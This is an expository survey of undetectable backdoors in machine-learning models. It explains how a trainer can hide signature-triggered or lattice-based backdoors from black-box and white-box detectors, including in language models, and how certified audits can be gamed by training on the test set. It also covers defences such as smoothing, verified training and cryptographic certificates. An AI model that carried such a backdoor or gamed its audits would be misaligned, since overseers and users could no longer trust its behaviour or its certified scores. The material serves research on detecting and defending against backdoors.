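The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces, whatever the data. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the observer can see:

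- **Black-box undetectability** covers observers who can only query the model. They may send any inputs they like and see the outputs.
- **White-box undetectability** also covers observers who have the model's complete description, including every weight. In the 2022 constructions, they may have the training data as well.

Many honestly trained classifiers also make mistakes when someone changes an input slightly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and anyone can search for them. A backdoor lets the holder of a key cause such mistakes, and a trainer can add a backdoor even to a model that had no adversarial examples.

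Both definitions compare the backdoored model with the output of a particular training algorithm. A proof of white-box undetectability therefore requires a precise description of the weights that honest training produces.

### Any model, for observers who only query it

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, the same assumption required for the watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid digital signature.

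The proof is a short reduction. If a tester without the signing key finds an input on which the two models differ, that input must contain a valid signature, so the tester has forged one. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who can read the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so someone who inspects the weights may discover it.

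This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new triggered input. The company in the bank example could sell thousands of altered applications without any customer learning how to alter another.

The theorem is asymptotic, but a trainer can choose a signature scheme with 128 bits of security. The model's inputs must be large enough to hold a signature, which takes 512 bits in a common elliptic-curve scheme, so a model that reads only a few short fields can't be backdoored this way. Images are large enough, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the signature approach to image classifiers.

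Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent, only one layer deeper and of similar size, that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever error the client tries to reduce. A client might become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect, but that would not reveal whether the model had a backdoor.

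### Networks of random features, for observers who see everything

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, those trained with the random Fourier features method, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. These networks have one hidden layer. The training program draws that layer's weights at random from a bell curve, keeps them fixed, and adjusts only the weights that combine the layer's outputs.

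A dishonest trainer can run this program faithfully on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. The replacements look like ordinary draws from the bell curve but contain a pattern that only the trainer knows. The guarantee holds even if the trainer hands over the random numbers along with the finished model.

The proof again shows that a detector could be used to solve a hard problem. Suppose an efficient program can recognise backdoored networks. Given a batch of numbers that are either honestly generated or patterned, anyone could run the rest of the training program on them and then run the detector on the resulting network. The detector's output would show which kind of numbers they were, so detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as telling the two kinds apart.

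That task is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. It is hard if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve both of two standard problems about finding short vectors in lattices. These problems are among the main foundations of post-quantum cryptography, and they differ from the more specialised lattice problem that HAWK relied on. The theorem also assumes that the trained classifier is never too close to undecided on a valid input, since the trigger may fail on inputs where it is.

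Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for networks of random ReLU features, which replace negative values with zero. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that high-dimensional data vary slightly more along one hidden direction. This hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, under which no efficient algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. The trigger can turn negative classifications into positive ones, but not the reverse. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a detector's advantage against this backdoor tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

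Both random-feature backdoors are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can trigger the model on other inputs. The trainer would therefore lose exclusive control if one such pair leaked. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports a software implementation of the Fourier version, which had existed only as a theorem.

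### What a passing test suite establishes

A test suite is an efficient algorithm that queries a model and returns "pass" or "fail", so black-box undetectability applies to it directly:

|Pr[honest model passes] − Pr[backdoored model passes]| ≤ negl(λ).

Suppose a client thinks there is a 1% chance that the trainer planted such a backdoor, and honest models pass the suite 95% of the time. Backdoored models also pass 95% of the time, up to a negligible difference, so after a pass the chance of a backdoor is still 1%. No feasible amount of further testing helps, even if the tests adapt to the model's earlier answers. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient inspection of the weights helps either.

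Passing the suite still puts an upper limit on the model's error rate on randomly drawn loan applications, by the 3/n rule. A backdoored model can stay within that limit because triggered inputs almost never turn up in a random sample. The suite can also catch cruder backdoors that lack these guarantees.

The theorem assumes that the tester has neither the key nor any inputs altered with it. If criminals used the backdoor once the model was in use, and the bank later collected the applications they had altered, it could compare these with the originals and see that trivial changes had reversed the decisions.

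An efficient program that certifies models as free of adversarial examples, and never certifies a vulnerable one, must reject backdoored models. If it cannot distinguish them from honestly trained models, it must also reject nearly all of the honestly trained ones, however robust they are. Certification that relies only on the finished model therefore fails for any training method that has an undetectable backdoor.

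### Why the proofs do not carry over to pretrained networks

Modern networks also start from random weights, but many steps of gradient descent then change them. The final weights depend on the data, the architecture and the order of the training examples, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. A proof about a pretrained network therefore cannot compare patterned numbers with a known distribution, the way a proof about random features can compare them with a bell curve.

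The missing proof should not reassure a client much, because nobody has shown that a detector exists either. Black-box undetectability still applies to pretrained networks, because the signature theorem holds for any weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gets around the problem by changing what honest training produces. It considers training pipelines that end with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. A trainer can then plant white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoors after any training method. The paper also extends the idea to language models.

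Cryptographers have candidate constructions of this kind of obfuscation based on well-studied assumptions, but the constructions are far too slow for practical use. The backdoored models are also indistinguishable from honest ones only if the honest models are obfuscated too. A client could avoid this type of backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

Eggen and colleagues also describe a backdoor that Draguns and colleagues designed for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. No efficient observer can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the model's weights, but an inspector might still notice that the backdoor exists.

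### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result for deep networks in July 2026. Their undetectability guarantee is statistical, so it limits even observers with unlimited computing power. It covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n input numbers into m, using random weights from a bell curve that training never changes.
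- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

This backdoor, unlike the earlier ones, lets its holder alter any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. This could cause false matches in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images show the same thing.

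Every network of this kind already contains pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but finding one without the key is as hard as solving standard lattice problems. A dishonest trainer generates the first layer together with a key that reveals such pairs. This hardly changes the distribution of the networks.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no observer's advantage can exceed roughly √(m/n). If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. An observer guessing whether a network was honest or backdoored would be right at most about 55% of the time. For the same sizes, the backdoor produces outputs about 2^90 times closer together than any efficient attacker could achieve without the key. Distortion in the later layers reduces this factor.

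An advantage of 0.1 is not negligible, and the bound cannot be lowered much for the same input length, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple, efficient test that achieves an advantage of this order. Lowering the bound to 2^-128 would require an input 2^256 times as long as the compressed version. Advantages of around 0.1 also accumulate across networks, so a client who received a few thousand independently trained networks from the same provider could probably tell whether the provider was backdooring them.

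The same paper criticizes the 2022 construction for random Fourier features. Without the key, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples at least as good as those the key provides, an observation Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner little advantage over other attackers. The attack must work about equally well on honestly trained networks of the same type, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

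Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the backdoor. A trainer could keep it as proof of having trained a model, and anyone could verify the claim with two queries.

### Two attempts on modern image classifiers

In May 2026, two teams tried to extend white-box undetectability to networks used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) work with pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Since the honest weights have no known distribution, they create one by adding random noise to the pretrained weights. They prove that telling a backdoored model from a noisy copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA. As in the 2022 version for ReLU networks, the detector's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible.

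Eggen and colleagues object that nobody trains models by adding this noise, so the proof compares the backdoored model with something that does not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copies are legitimate models because, under a condition on the classifier's confidence, they make the same predictions as the original and contain no trigger, so a sound detector should accept them. The theorem constrains any detector that has to accept noisy copies, but it does not apply to a client who is willing to reject them along with the backdoored models.

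The experiments used three architectures and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 (about 2^-3), which is close to guessing but much larger than cryptographic security allows.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which seems hard to reconcile with undetectability at these sizes. If the noisy copies make exactly the same predictions as the original, an observer who knows the original's accuracy can check for the drop. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points, so even the smallest drop would be visible. However, a client who downloads a model from a stranger may not know how accurate it should be.

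Eggen and colleagues built backdoors for a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, with high success rates and very little loss of accuracy. The backdoors use directions that the network has already learned for telling classes apart, so they add less foreign structure. Five kinds of defence, including pruning and adding noise to the weights, failed to neutralise the backdoors without making the model unusable. But their undetectability is a conjecture. Eggen and colleagues show that a detector would have to distinguish two unknown distributions of weights, but they do not prove that this is hard, and the failure of five existing defences is only empirical evidence.

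| Version | Models covered | Observer sees | Undetectability relies on | Limit on a detector's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any, if inputs are large enough | Outputs | One-way functions | Negligible |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Everything | Lattice problems | Negligible |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Everything | Planted clique; proof only sketched | Tends to zero |
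| Obfuscation | Networks whose honest training ends in obfuscation | Everything | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Negligible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Everything | No hardness assumption | About √(m/n) |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Everything | Sparse PCA | Tends to zero |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer | Everything | A conjecture about trained weights | None proved |

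### Smoothing the answers

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, in which the client makes several copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the unmodified model on them, and averages the answers. Two nearby inputs produce similar distributions of noisy copies, so their averaged answers must be similar too.

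For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, and noise of standard deviation σ, moving an input by a distance t provably changes the smoothed output by at most about 3.84 · t/σ. This bound holds for every such model, even one built maliciously, so smoothing neutralises backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the noise.

Smoothing can reduce accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of input values. For example, with 10,000 values between 0 and 1 and a trigger of distance 1, limiting the trigger's effect to 0.25 requires σ of about 15.4. To guarantee an added error below 0.1, L must then be at most about 0.00003, so the correct answer can vary by only 0.003 across all possible inputs. A guarantee that allows an error of 0.1 is nearly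 useless for such a task. The added error can be smaller than this bound in practice, and a client can check by measuring the smoothed model's accuracy on real data.

A trainer who knows how much noise the client will add during smoothing can design a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that their signature-based backdoor can be made to tolerate noise. Smoothing guarantees only that nearby inputs get similar answers, which may all be wrong, so a malicious trainer could mislabel one applicant's record and all inputs close to it. Smoothing also doesn't help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which already produces outputs that are too similar.

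### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by querying the model far from the suspicious input. They start from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 58, a user picks a random number, say 86, and uses the program to compute 37 + 86, which is 23, and 58 − 86, which is 72. The user then uses the program to add 23 and 72 and gets 95.

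Each attempt uses three answers, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority result of many attempts is almost certainly right. Repeating the attempt works, unlike repeating a single prompt, because each attempt uses different, randomly chosen questions.

For machine learning, the aim is to produce a new model that is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The defender first defines a clean model for the task, and the method must produce a model that meets this definition from any sufficiently accurate model the trainer supplies. This covers all backdoors, including ones nobody has invented yet, and the defender never looks at the weights. The method works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give methods for two kinds of task.

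**Functions with few, large Fourier coefficients** include shallow decision trees and functions of a few inputs. Each coefficient measures how strongly the correct answer depends on the parity of a particular set of yes-or-no inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which coefficients are large, then estimates their sizes from trustworthy data. Any accurate model leads to the same list, so the trainer's choices don't affect the result. The guarantee is statistical, with negligible error.

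For decision trees of depth 7 with 128 input variables, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take about 1.8 million tests without an error. The theorem also requires every combination of input values to be equally likely, which is rare in real data.

For linear and polynomial functions, the defender cleans one answer at a time. For a chosen input, the defender picks random points on a line through it, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates from the outputs. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the model is probably accurate there, even if the trainer corrupted everything near the chosen input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

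For linear functions, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n, and the defender needs no new data. But extrapolation magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the true value, the basic method needs the model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/2,000 when n is 100. An improved method magnifies errors less if the noise in the true data is not malicious. For polynomials, the magnification grows quickly with the degree.

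No method of this kind can work efficiently for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, the defender learns no more from querying a suspect model than from ordinary labelled examples, so removing the backdoor takes as much work as training a new model. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues studied a different setting, in which the attacker chooses the task and the input is random, and found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. Nobody has identified a structure in language modelling that would let these methods work.

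### Verifying the training and its randomness

A client could also prevent some backdoors by requiring a cryptographic proof that the provider ran an agreed training program on agreed data. This would rule out the signature backdoor, since the agreed program would not produce that model, and changes made to the weights after training, as in the two attacks on image classifiers. It would not rule out the random-feature backdoors or the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, because in those attacks the trainer runs the agreed program and tampers only with its random numbers.

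The 2022 paper suggests three ways to close this gap. The client can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together. For example, each server can commit to a random string before seeing the others, and then they all open their commitments and add the strings modulo 2. The result is random if at least one server is honest and none can back out after seeing the other strings.

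A proof of training combined with trustworthy randomness would rule out every backdoor that requires a departure from the agreed procedure, whatever the model's architecture. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, even for light fine-tuning, and nobody has done it for the full training of a leading model.

The client and provider also have to agree on the data and the program in advance, and a backdoor already present in either would survive. Agreeing in advance is realistic when a client only rents computing power. But many clients hire a provider because they do not know how to train a model, so they would have to trust the provider's choice of program before they could verify that the provider had followed it.

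## What can be certified about a model's behaviour

A client can verify where an answer came from and still know little about whether to trust it. The table lists what each guarantee establishes, alongside a claim about behaviour that is easy to confuse with it.

| Guarantee | Exact proposition | Claim that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The detector flags text written independently of the secret key with only negligible probability. | The flagged text is accurate and harmless. |
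| Proof of execution | The prover knows weights W that match the commitment C and satisfy y = f(x; W). | The answer y is a good response to the prompt x. |
| Attestation with a weight hash | A key that the chip maker certified signed a report that the measured code had loaded weights with hash h. | The model with hash h is safe to use. |

### A harmful answer with every guarantee intact

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for questions about medicines on attested hardware, watermarks its text, and attaches a proof to every answer. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the chatbot explains how to give the adult dose.

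An investigator later confirms that the detector finds the watermark, the proof verifies, and the hash in the attestation matches the advertised model. All the guarantees held, and together they show that this model, running on this hardware, gave the dangerous answer. That may help a court decide who was responsible, but it did not protect the child.

Suppose the trainer also planted a signature backdoor, so that the model recommends a particular product whenever a prompt contains a valid signature. Because the signature check is part of the model the company committed to, the company can prove triggered answers as easily as ordinary ones, and the proofs of triggered answers in effect certify that the backdoor worked as designed.

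These guarantees have to apply equally to good and bad answers. An honest provider has to be able to prove that each answer came from the model, including the harmful ones. An undetectable watermark leaves both the quality of answers and the rate of harmful ones practically unchanged.

### What a statement needs before anyone can prove it

Each proposition in the table is about a relation that someone can write down exactly. Given W, for example, a program can compute f(x; W) and compare the result with y. Peng and colleagues divide verifiable machine learning into proofs of training, testing and inference. All three can show that a result matches a declared computation, but not that the computation was a good one to run.

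Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A user wants the car to stop at stop signs, and a developer turns this wish into a program that reads the sensors and sends a stop signal. Cryptography can certify that the signal came from running that program on that sensor data, but not that the program recognises stop signs. Similarly, a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

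"Behaves safely" is hard to turn into a relation of this kind because there is no agreed rule for deciding whether an answer to a prompt is safe. The same facts about a chemical may protect one reader and help another hurt someone. A developer can use a classifier, a program that scores answers for harm, as the rule. This gives an exact statement to prove, but only about the classifier's score, which can be wrong.

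A proof of execution covers one prompt, whereas safety concerns every prompt a model might receive. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows about 10^50 different ten-token prompts, so nobody can run a model on all of them. Most attempts to certify behaviour therefore use a sample of prompts.

### Proving a test score

In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues let a developer prove how well a secret model scored on a test. The two sides act in a fixed order:

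1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores that will pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting score.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in the range.

The score is normally the model's loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. For a safety audit, the auditor might send dangerous requests paired with refusals, so that a low loss means the model is likely to refuse. Other scoring rules test fairness by comparing the loss on two groups of texts, or check for signs that the model has memorised a private document.

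The proving time does not depend on how long the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data to get these figures, and did not time complete proofs. At 53 seconds each, proving 10,000 such tests would occupy a GPU for about six days. For proofs of training, Liang and colleagues cite 328 seconds per training step on an image model with only 3.5 million parameters. That figure is for ZKAudit, a system from the 2024 paper *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*.

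A certificate covers only the score stated in it. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A developer could truthfully certify the biomedical improvement and leave out the worse result on the original text. The zkLLMPoT paper warns against reading its certificates as broader guarantees of safety.

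### When the developer knows the test

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen if the developer sees the test before committing to a model. In the paper's main example, an insurance company wants to deny as many claims as possible but must first prove to an auditor that its model is accurate.

The company takes the auditor's test cases, labels them correctly, and puts them in its training data. It also adds slightly altered copies of each one, labelled "deny". It then trains a decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of checks. The finished tree gets a perfect score on the test, but Luck and colleagues prove that it approves a claim only if the claim is almost identical to one of the test cases.

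A proof of training would not expose this, because the company trains the tree correctly and cheats only in its choice of data. Adding more copies of the test cases also makes the training data pass a standard statistical comparison with the test data. In experiments, such models scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new cases from the same source. A similar attack made models that were almost completely unfair in use look almost perfectly fair in the audit. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are only preliminary.

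Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography is sound, but the schemes prove a statement about a particular test set, while their users want to know about future cases.

The remedy is to commit to the model before testing it, as zkLLMPoT does. Luck and colleagues prove that this works if the auditor draws the test cases at random from the population of interest. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and passes any model that gets at most 7% of 10,000 cases wrong. A model whose true error rate is above 9% then has at most about a 0.0007 (2^-10) chance of passing. Once the developer has seen the cases, the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

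### Ten thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts after the commitment, the model answers all of them acceptably, and the developer proves this with an error of 2^-127. By the 3/n rule,

Pr[the model passes although its failure rate is above 3 in 10,000] ≤ 0.05 + 2^-127.

The second term is about 10^37 times smaller than the first, so a stronger proof would make no difference. It also wouldn't matter if the developer needed 10,000 separate proofs, because their errors could add up to only about 2^-114. If the model then answered a billion queries from the same distribution, the audit would be consistent with 300,000 failures.

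The auditor can get more confidence from the same tests only by making a weaker claim. Setting (1 − p)^10,000 equal to 2^-128 gives a p of about 0.009, so the auditor can say with cryptographic confidence that the failure rate is below 0.9%. That rate would allow about 9 million failures in a billion queries.

Real queries may also differ from the test prompts. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) measures this difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the distance is τ, the failure rate can change by as much as τ. A distance of 0.01 would raise the bound from 0.03% to 1.03%, or 10.3 million failures in a billion queries. The bound does not cover prompts that an attacker chooses, including ones that trigger a backdoor.

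### Who judges the answers

Someone has to decide whether each of the 10,000 answers is acceptable, often by reading it. Couteau and colleagues study how an auditor can leave most of this work to the model's owner without trusting the owner.

In the simplest version, the owner labels all the answers and sends the labels to the auditor, who checks a few at random. If the owner's reported harm rate is wrong by one percentage point, at least 100 of the 10,000 labels must be wrong. An auditor who checks 300 labels will miss all the wrong ones only about 5% of the time. In general, to detect a discrepancy of g, the number of answers the auditor must judge is proportional to 1/g, and the number the owner must judge is proportional to 1/g².

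The auditor still has to collect the full set of test cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates not close to 0 or 1, interacting with the owner cannot reduce the number of fresh samples below the order of 1/g². An auditor can avoid collecting them by using synthetic prompts from a public generator. The auditor and owner fix the model and the judging rules, then use a future lottery result to choose the prompts. The owner runs the model on them once, and any number of auditors can check the results with little computation. But the certificate then applies only to the generator's prompts, so auditors need other evidence that these resemble real ones.

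Honest judges also disagree. If the owner's and the auditor's judges give different verdicts on 2% of answers, the method can distinguish an acceptable harm rate from an unacceptable one only if the two rates are more than four percentage points apart, so it could not confirm a rate of 3 in 10,000.

### Benchmarks in attested hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment instead of a cryptographic proof. The developer sends encrypted weights to this hardware, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the weights, code and questions. When a customer later uses the model, the hardware also signs each answer, so the customer can check that it came from the audited weights.

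The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train on them unless they leak. This is an alternative to choosing new questions after a commitment, but it relies on the hardware to keep the questions secret.

In the prototype, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, 12 of the 500 answers (2.4%) were toxic. The attestation is evidence that the model got this score, but it does not make the answers less toxic. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 1% to 4%.

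The hardware had too little memory for the full model, so the design includes a signed statement that the compressed version came from the original. This statement does not show that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU, though part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the two could process.

The prototype ran on CPUs and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, but their price list shows that this leaves out the extra cost of the protected environment. GPUs with confidential computing now avoid most of this overhead. Customers must also trust the hardware's supplier, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several suppliers' hardware so that each customer can rely on whichever supplier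 they trust, but a flaw in any one supplier's hardware could then expose the weights and the questions.

### What certified tests are good for

Certified tests prevent two kinds of fraud that customers could hardly detect on their own. A developer cannot have a careful model audited and then serve a cheaper one, because the answers would no longer match the audited commitment. It also cannot report a score that the model never achieved. Schnabl and colleagues add that their system catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or deploying the wrong version. They suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the system to prove which model was driving and what it had scored.

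Proof that a committed model got a certain score on a certain test is a substantial improvement on a number in a company's announcement. If everyone accepts the score, the remaining argument is about whether the test was any good, and outside experts can contribute to it without seeing the weights, at least when the questions are public.

The tools also let an auditor confirm a model's score without seeing the model. This removes one of the usual reasons companies give for refusing an audit, which is that it would expose their secrets.

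### Behaviour that can be stated exactly

Couteau and colleagues show that many common measures of behaviour reduce to the probability that a yes-or-no rule holds for a random case, or to a comparison of a few such probabilities. In the table, X is a random input, M(X) is the model's output, Y is the correct answer, and t is a limit the auditor chooses.

| Property | Exact statement | What people still have to choose |
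|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pr[M(X) ≠ Y] ≤ t | The source of the correct answers |
| Equal approval rates | Two groups' probabilities of approval differ by at most t | The groups, and how to compare them |
| Calibration | Among cases that the model scores as s, the predicted event happens with probability s | The scores or ranges of scores to check |
| Harm rate | Pr[a fixed rule labels M(X) harmful] ≤ t | The judging rule |
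| Average robustness | Pr[M(X) ≠ M(X′)] ≤ t, where X′ is a randomly altered copy of X | The way to alter X |

Fairness has several exact definitions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Suppose one model approves 51% of one group and 50% of another, while a second model approves 2% and 1%. Both have a gap of one percentage point, but the second approves one group twice as often as the other, so it looks far less fair if the auditor compares ratios. Couteau and colleagues call the choice between such measures normative, meaning that it depends on values rather than mathematics.

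Certified statements about small groups are also sensitive to differences between the test distribution and the real one. If a group makes up 5% of the test distribution and the two distributions are 0.01 apart, the bound allows the group's true approval rate to differ from the certified rate by up to 50 percentage points.

All the properties in the table are averages. The robustness measure, for example, is how often a random alteration changes the answer, so an attacker may still find one that does. Simpler properties can be certified for every input. Smoothing limits how much a small change to an input can affect the averaged output of any model, and a program can check that an answer follows a required format. For an AI agent, some of the most useful exact rules concern what it is allowed to do.

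### Certificates for single actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a proof to each important action, such as paying an invoice or deploying code. The proof would show that the action satisfies a formal rule, and the receiving system would reject any action without a valid proof.

The first step is to turn the rule into an arithmetic expression that is 0 if the rule holds and positive if it does not. The condition that a equals b becomes (a − b)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

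Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the payment p equals the total t and the approver, whose staff number is a, is employee 1 or employee 2. The rule becomes

(p − t)² + (a − 1)²(a − 2)² = 0.

A correct payment approved by employee 2 gives 0. An overpayment of 20 approved by employee 3 gives 400 + 4 = 404, so the system should reject it. But 404 equals 0 in arithmetic modulo 101, because 404 = 4 × 101. A proof system that used the formula unchanged in that arithmetic would certify the forbidden payment. Translating a rule for a real proof system therefore takes care, and one option Gabbay suggests is to use a system that works with integers.

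This approach supports stronger claims about behaviour than a test score can, because it does not depend on a sample or on the model being trustworthy. If the proof system is sound and the translation is correct, even a backdoored agent has only a negligible chance of getting a forbidden action accepted, whatever prompt it receives. The guarantee covers only actions that are checked.

A certificate also covers only what the rule says. The invoice rule does not require the invoice to be genuine, so an agent could pay a forged one and still have a valid certificate. Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the rule is the right one, and that mathematics, logic and cryptography cannot establish this by themselves. The paper is a proposal, and Gabbay is still working on a practical implementation.

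### Models that prove their own answers

For some tasks, a short calculation can show that an answer is correct, however the model found it. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum use this idea to train self-proving models to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier is a fixed procedure that people specify by hand, and that it checks each answer as the model produces it.

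For example, suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and it answers 6 with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not pass, because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6, never 3.

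Here soundness holds for every input and every model, including one trained to deceive, and it needs no hardness assumption. But soundness does not mean that the model will succeed. The model might give the right answer with a faulty proof, or fail on large numbers, and researchers have to measure how often this happens by testing it on a sample. The verifier protects the user from wrong answers, but sometimes the user gets no accepted answer.

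A verifier of this kind requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for a greatest common divisor but not for harmless medical advice. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores trained verifiers, which could extend the method to tasks where nobody can write the check by hand. The chance that such a verifier accepts a wrong answer generally has to be measured too. The same is true when a person does the checking, because soundness proofs normally assume the verifier carries out every step correctly.
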